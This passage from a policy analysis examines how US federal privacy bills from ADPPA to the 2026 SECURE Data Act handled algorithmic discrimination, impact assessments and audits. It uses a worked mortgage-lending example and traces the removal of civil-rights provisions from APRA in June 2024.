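Brody also wanted the model bill's narrower definition of a covered algorithm. It covers algorithms that use AI, machine learning or similarly complex techniques, but only when they play a part in a "consequential action" in an area such as credit, housing or employment. It also covers a fixed procedure that such a system produces, like a points table generated by machine learning. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025) kept the link to consequential actions.

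This definition would exempt the landlord's spreadsheet, but it would also exempt some simple rules that can discriminate. The model bill requires no audit if a bank manager decides by hand to reject everyone who has lived at their address for less than two years, even though the results could be as unequal as a neural network's.

The initial screening would exempt fewer algorithms than Brody's description suggests. The model bill defines harm as any adverse effect that is more than minimal. Being refused a loan clearly qualifies, so almost every lending model would need a full audit. Harmless software would avoid the audit mainly because of the narrower definition.

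### One lender under three sets of rules

Suppose a mortgage lender that qualifies as a large data holder licenses a scoring model from a software company. In one year, 10,000 white applicants and 5,000 Black applicants apply. The lender approves 6,000 of the white applicants (60 percent) and 2,100 of the Black applicants (42 percent). The ratio of the Black approval rate to the white approval rate is 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70.

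Federal hiring guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a rough sign of disparate impact. The lender would have needed to approve 300 more Black applicants to reach 0.80. But those guidelines apply to employment, and neither privacy bill set a threshold or chose a measure. The lender could instead compare rejection rates, which were 45 percent higher for Black applicants. It could also compare only applicants with similar incomes and debts, which might make the gap much smaller.

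Under ADPPA, the software company would have to review the model before release if it handles covered data itself. The lender would have to assess the model every year and send the FTC a report that describes what it is doing about disparate impact. It would not have to state the 0.70 ratio, hire an auditor or publish anything. Both bills treated lenders that followed existing financial-privacy rules as complying with "related" provisions, but those rules don't cover algorithm testing, so the duty to assess the model would probably still apply.

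APRA's April draft adds the notice and the opt-out. An applicant who suspects the model is unfair can ask the lender not to use it. That might help the applicant, but it would not fix the model for everyone else. Most applicants would also have little reason to opt out, because the notice does not have to mention the 0.70 ratio.

Under the model bill, the software company and the lender each hire an auditor before the algorithm goes into use. At the end of the year, an auditor must describe the racial disparity and explain how it was measured. The lender publishes a summary and sends one to the software company, which can check whether other lenders using the algorithm have the same disparity.

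None of these testing procedures prohibits the lender from using a model simply because its ratio is 0.70. Whether the lender may keep using it depends on the separate ban on discrimination, and under ADPPA and APRA it is unsettled whether that ban covers disparate impact.

Section 101 of the model bill resolves that question by defining the disparate impact it prohibits as an *unjustified* difference. The lender and a challenger could argue over necessity and less harmful alternatives, much as in an employment case. If the auditor found a version that predicted defaults equally well and approved 50 percent of Black applicants, raising the ratio to 0.83, the lender would struggle to defend the original. If no such version existed, the original could be legal even with a ratio of 0.70.

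Section 201 of the model bill also requires companies to take reasonable steps against harms identified in an audit. But in his testimony on the testing rules, Brody cited only section 102 and asked for new definitions. If Congress had added only those definitions to APRA, the public would have learned more about the lender's model, but the lender would have had no clearer duty to change it.

### The case that the assessments were too weak

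The Nexus of Privacy's *ADPPA's algorithmic impact assessments are too weak to protect civil rights* mainly objected to the removal of outside auditors from ADPPA in July 2022. A company that assesses itself chooses which measure to use, which groups to compare and how to explain the results. If it doesn't publish those results, nobody outside the government can check them.

The deleted clause was less strict than this criticism implies. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022), it called for an external auditor or researcher only "to the extent possible", so a company could have said that using one was not possible. But even a weak clause would have made companies explain why they had not used one.

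A reasonable argument for keeping assessments private is that a company that must publish bad results has an incentive to choose tests that are unlikely to find any. Brody favored publication, quoting Louis Brandeis's line that sunlight is "the best disinfectant". The model bill is a sensible compromise because it gives regulators the full report and the public a summary. But publication is useful only if the company has measured the right thing, and the model bill leaves the method to the auditor, whom the company chooses and pays.

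Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. Brody's screening step has a similar problem because it also gives companies discretion. A company that finds no plausible harm must keep a record of that finding for five years, but it does not have to send it to the FTC or publish it.

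### The case that they were too burdensome

The main business objection is that broad testing rules add costs to harmless software and delay new products. This objection is fairly weak against ADPPA's yearly assessment, because only large companies had to do it, they could focus on the parts of an algorithm that posed a risk, and the FTC could exempt low-risk systems. The design evaluation is harder to defend. ADPPA's small-business section gave small companies relief from several duties but not this one, so a ten-person start-up with a lending model would have had to complete it.

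Brody's replacement would have put less of a burden on companies with simple software but more on those with lending or hiring models. Section 102 has no exemption for small companies. A small lender would have to pay for an audit before using a model and another every year, and a developer that updates its model often could need repeated reviews. The model bill reduces this burden somewhat by allowing the initial screening of an update to cover only the change, and by letting a company that both builds and uses an algorithm combine its reports. Congress could have reduced it further by requiring outside audits only from large data holders and letting smaller companies assess themselves.

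Brody and the software industry held similar views on dividing responsibilities. Shaundra Watson of BSA, a software trade group, told Andrews that the bill should assign roles properly so that each company handled the risks it could control. Brody made the same argument for separating developers from deployers, and said the separation would give businesses clearer guidance.

### The May 2024 revision

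The revised APRA draft of May 21, 2024 made some of the changes Brody wanted. It narrowed the definition of covered algorithms to those that make consequential decisions, as Fierce Healthcare's *EC updates APRA discussion draft ahead markup* reported. It also filled the gap in the opt-out by letting people ask for a human to make the decision, according to National Law Review's *American Privacy Rights Act Advances with Significant Revisions*.

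The revision's changes to the testing rules were mixed. R Street Institute's *Analyzing the Latest Changes to the American Privacy Rights Act* explained that large data holders could now use a certified independent auditor or send their own assessments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy and does not enforce consumer law. The revision also removed the list of five harms that assessments had to address, including both references to disparate impact. The lender in the example could have avoided an outside audit by assessing itself, and the testing rules would no longer have required it to address disparate impact.

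## The removal of the civil-rights provisions in June 2024 and what followed

The May revision weakened APRA's testing rules, but it kept the ban on discrimination and the right to opt out. On May 23, 2024, the House subcommittee where Brody had testified a month earlier approved that draft and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. A new draft released on June 20 dropped the ban, the algorithm assessments and the opt-out. The deleted sections had filled 13 of the earlier draft's 174 pages, according to The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed*.

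The committee planned its markup for June 27, which gave opponents a week. On June 24 the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law urged members to vote against the draft unless they restored the civil-rights provisions and closed its privacy loopholes. The next day, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024), from 56 organizations, asked for a postponement. The organizations complained that the sponsors had cut the provisions without consulting stakeholders or studying the effects. That same day McMorris Rodgers and Pallone introduced the bill as H.R. 8818, still without the provisions. On June 27, minutes before the markup, a Republican staff member announced in the hearing room that the committee had canceled it.

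The letter lists Brody as one of three contacts. The letter and the June 24 statement both come from organizations, so they are not direct evidence of his own views. But the statement repeats, almost word for word, the definition of privacy's purpose that he gave Congress in 2022.

### The Lawyers' Committee's objections

The organization mainly objected that a privacy law without an anti-discrimination rule misses its own purpose, and called such a law "a house with no foundation". Data minimization under APRA did not require a customer's consent for permitted uses, so customers would have to trust companies with their data. The organization argued that this trust depended on civil-rights guardrails.

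This is a good argument for the ban, but the rest of the bill could still have helped protect civil rights. Brody had told Congress that many discriminatory harms would not happen if companies collected less data, and H.R. 8818 still limited collection. The limits would have helped least with data that a company needs, such as the address an online shop uses to deliver an order. Without the ban, the FTC could have argued that setting prices by address went beyond what delivery requires, but it could not have argued under the bill that the prices were discriminatory.

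The organization also pointed out that the deleted language had bipartisan precedent. ADPPA, which contained it, had passed the committee 53–2. Earlier proposals from both parties, including Cantwell's Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act and McMorris Rodgers's Control Our Data Act, also had anti-discrimination provisions. The 53–2 vote doesn't prove that 53 members wanted the ban, since they were voting on a bill that also gave businesses preemption. McMorris Rodgers's record is better evidence of bipartisan support, because she had put her name to anti-discrimination language in three proposals before she agreed to drop it.

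The statement also objected to how the bill treated data on personal devices. It said that if data stayed on a phone, companies would be free of minimization rules, protections for children, advertising limits and lawsuits from injured consumers. A shopping app could, for example, record where a phone has been and use that record, on the phone, to choose which price to display. The customer could pay more even though the shop's servers never received the location history. The organization expected the loophole to grow as phones became able to do more of this processing.

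A company that leaves data on the phone cannot leak or sell it, which is a sensible reason to treat such data more lightly. But that reason does not apply to discrimination, where the harm comes from what the program does with the data. The sponsors could have relaxed the rules on storage while keeping those on how data is used.

### Preemption and Brody's bargain

The statement's conclusion that the draft was "weaker than state laws it is preempting" was based on the device loophole and is too broad as a general claim. Most state privacy laws had no explicit ban on discrimination either, and nearly all lacked a private right of action, whereas H.R. 8818 would have let people sue over some violations. The bill would have been an improvement for residents of the 31 states with no comprehensive privacy law.

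The claim is stronger under the test Brody proposed in April, that a federal law should be at least as strong as the state laws it displaces. A bill can fail that test by being weaker than one strong state law on one important point. Maryland enacted an explicit ban in May, and H.R. 8818 had none.

It is less clear that H.R. 8818 would have preempted Maryland's ban. APRA's April draft would have preempted state rules "covered by" its provisions but spared state civil-rights laws. Under wording like that, Maryland could have argued that its ban survived because the federal bill no longer covered the subject. A company would have answered that the ban was part of a privacy law, and that Congress meant to preempt such laws.

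Brody's acceptance of an "imperfect but needed bargain" in April is consistent with the organization's opposition in June. Under the April draft, states would have lost much of their power over privacy, while people nationwide would have gained data limits, a right to sue and civil-rights protections. The June draft removed the civil-rights protections but would still have taken away much of the states' power. Brody had accepted other defects, such as the lack of statutory damages for discrimination, but those weakened enforcement of the ban on discrimination without removing it.

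Whether a weaker federal law would have been better than none is harder to judge. The organization's position makes most sense if Congress was unlikely to return to the subject. Businesses wanted preemption more than anything else in a federal law, so once they had it, civil-rights groups would have had little left to offer in exchange for a ban.

### Who sought the cut

IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain* reported that McMorris Rodgers and Pallone both agreed to the June text. Their spokespeople did not answer The Record's request for comment. Joe Jones of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, made an informed guess that the deletion was probably the result of "horse trading", and noted that Pallone seemed to support the new draft after holding back from earlier ones.

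McMorris Rodgers may have given up the provisions to win Republican votes on the committee. That would explain the timing, but it is an inference. The simplest explanation, that House Republican leaders dictated the cut, is also an inference and does not fit the reporting well. Majority Leader Steve Scalise complained that McMorris Rodgers had not let him intervene in the drafting, according to a Punchbowl News report that IAPP summarized.

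### Why the committee canceled the markup

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights credited the civil-rights groups with the cancellation, as the title of its *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders* suggests. The letter had asked for a postponement, and two days later the committee called off the markup.

The evidence for Republican opposition is much stronger. House leaders held a call with committee members the evening before, and discussions continued into the morning, according to Axios' *What's next for the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). Punchbowl News reported that the leaders had excluded McMorris Rodgers from the call. Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican on the committee, had said that many of his colleagues were still wary of the private right of action. In *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup*, the law firm Akin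 Gump attributed the cancellation to opposition to that provision.

The sponsors' reactions also suggest that the markup was not canceled to satisfy the letter. Pallone protested against actions to "interfere with" the committee's process, which would be strange if he had canceled the markup for that reason. McMorris Rodgers said there had been "confusion and misrepresentation" about the bill and that its supporters needed to regroup. The letter may have contributed by making Democratic votes less certain and leaving McMorris Rodgers more dependent on Republicans, but this is hard to know because the committee never voted.

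### The case for a separate AI bill

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, said it was "pleased" that the provisions on civil rights and algorithms were gone, but did not explain why. It also welcomed a clause allowing companies to use ZIP-code-level location for some advertising. Together the two changes were worse for civil rights than either alone, because ZIP codes can stand in for race and the bill would no longer have banned using them to discriminate.

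Jones argued for separating the subjects. He compared privacy bills to Christmas trees on which legislators hang related wishes, and warned that "you can sometimes derail or delay progress when you add too much". He expected the deleted language to return in other legislation.

The argument was a poor predictor of votes in this case. ADPPA passed the committee easily with the civil-rights provisions, while APRA lost its civil-rights supporters when the provisions were dropped and still could not win over House Republican leaders. The private right of action was a bigger obstacle than the civil-rights provisions. SIIA itself still had five objections to the bill, including on sensitive data and advertising to children.

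A better argument for a separate bill is based on policy. A privacy law covers only algorithms that use personal data, while an AI law can cover any algorithm that affects someone's access to a job or a home. An AI law also has room to define disparate impact properly. The Lawyers' Committee had already taken this route with its 2023 model bill. The risk is that a separate bill would need its own majority, without preemption to attract business support.

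### What became of the provisions

H.R. 8818 was never marked up. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7890* (2024), prepared for a committee meeting that September, would have put APRA's text into a children's privacy bill. APRA expired with that Congress in January 2025. Its civil-rights ideas now survive mainly in a Maryland law and a Democratic bill on AI. The current Republican privacy bill also uses the words "civil rights," but with much less effect.

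| | Rule on discrimination | Algorithm testing | Right to sue | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland Online Data Privacy Act | Bans unlawful discrimination in goods and services | Company's own assessments of risky uses | None created | In force |
| AI Civil Rights Act | Bans discrimination by algorithm, including disparate impact | Independent audits where harm is plausible | Yes | Not enacted |
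| SECURE Data Act | Repeats existing federal law | None | No | Not enacted |

Maryland's privacy law took effect in October 2025 and applies to data processing from April 2026. Its discrimination ban resembles ADPPA's and adds sexual orientation and gender identity as protected traits, but it applies only to a company that "unlawfully" discriminates. If "unlawfully" means in violation of other statutes, the ban adds little to them, which is the problem Brody saw in Virginia's privacy law. Even then, Marylanders have more protection than federal law alone would give them, because the state's public-accommodation law covers shops and sex discrimination. Only the state can enforce the privacy law.

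### The AI Civil Rights Act

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in September 2024, three months after the civil-rights provisions were removed, and again in December 2025. The bill closely follows the Lawyers' Committee's model, and the organization endorsed it in 2024. In its report on 2025, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) said it had "championed" legislation in Congress against AI-driven discrimination.

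The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) settles several questions that ADPPA left open. It explicitly bans disparate impact, with the same defense for justified differences as the model bill. It also presumes that a court can judge an algorithm as a whole, so a rejected borrower would not have to identify which of a scoring model's hundreds of variables caused the disparity unless the company proved that the parts were separable.

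The bill would help with Brody's example of a retailer that bases prices on distance from a store. Its definition of a public accommodation includes businesses with no physical premises, and it protects income level, which ADPPA did not. The retailer would therefore have to justify charging more in poorer areas. But the bill covers only machine learning and similarly complex techniques, so a retailer using a simple distance formula could fall outside it. ADPPA's ban covered personal data regardless of how a company used it.

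The Senate bill, S. 3308, had five sponsors when Markey introduced it, all in the Democratic caucus. It and its House companion, H.R. 6356, will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

Federal agencies have moved further from disparate-impact enforcement. After Trump's April 2025 order, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in federally funded programs. Congress could better protect people from disparate impact by prohibiting it in a statute, which a president cannot repeal by order, and by letting individuals sue.

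### The SECURE Data Act

The main federal privacy bill of 2026 takes a different approach. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), or SECURE Data Act, on April 21. Section 3(c), headed "Civil rights", bars companies from processing personal data in violation of federal anti-discrimination law, which is already illegal. A shop that charges women more than men breaks no federal civil-rights statute, so it would not break section 3(c) either.

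Another section bars the FTC from enforcing this rule and requires it to pass any allegations to an agency with the power to act. State attorneys general could apparently enforce it, since the prohibition applies only to the FTC. They would first have to give the company 45 days to fix the problem, and if it did, the violation would no longer count.

The bill lets people opt out of automated decisions that deny them health care, rental housing or a job. The exclusions leave very little of this right:

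- Organizations covered by the federal health-privacy rules are exempt, which removes most hospitals and health insurers.
- The definition of "consumer" excludes people acting in an employment context, and the bill also exempts data on job applicants.
- Any human review or involvement takes a decision outside the opt-out, so a landlord could avoid it by having an employee glance at each score.

The opt-out does not cover credit, and the bill exempts financial institutions subject to federal financial-privacy law. The mortgage lender that ADPPA would have required to assess its scoring model would have no duties under this bill.

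Its preemption clause is also broader than APRA's, displacing any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", with no exception for civil-rights laws. Because one of those provisions concerns civil rights, a company could argue that the act displaces Maryland's ban and perhaps older state anti-discrimination laws where they apply to personal data. At a hearing on June 3, Pallone said the bill would invalidate state laws on civil rights, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). A court might read the clause more narrowly, but the bill fails Brody's test.

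Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC, whose board Brody had joined in January, testified that the bill's data minimization rules were weaker than those in earlier bipartisan bills. She said companies could keep collecting whatever data they liked as long as they disclosed it in a privacy policy. Republicans at the hearing mostly supported the bill and argued that one national standard would end a confusing patchwork of 22 state laws.

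The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights opposed the bill in its *Leadership Conference Letter to Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee* (2026). The organization reused a long passage from the 2024 letter it had led with the Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU, including the line that privacy rights and civil rights are "inextricably bound together". The legislative tracker LegiScan's page on the bill, *US HB8413* (2026), lists eleven Republican sponsors, no Democrats and no action since the bill was referred to committee in April.
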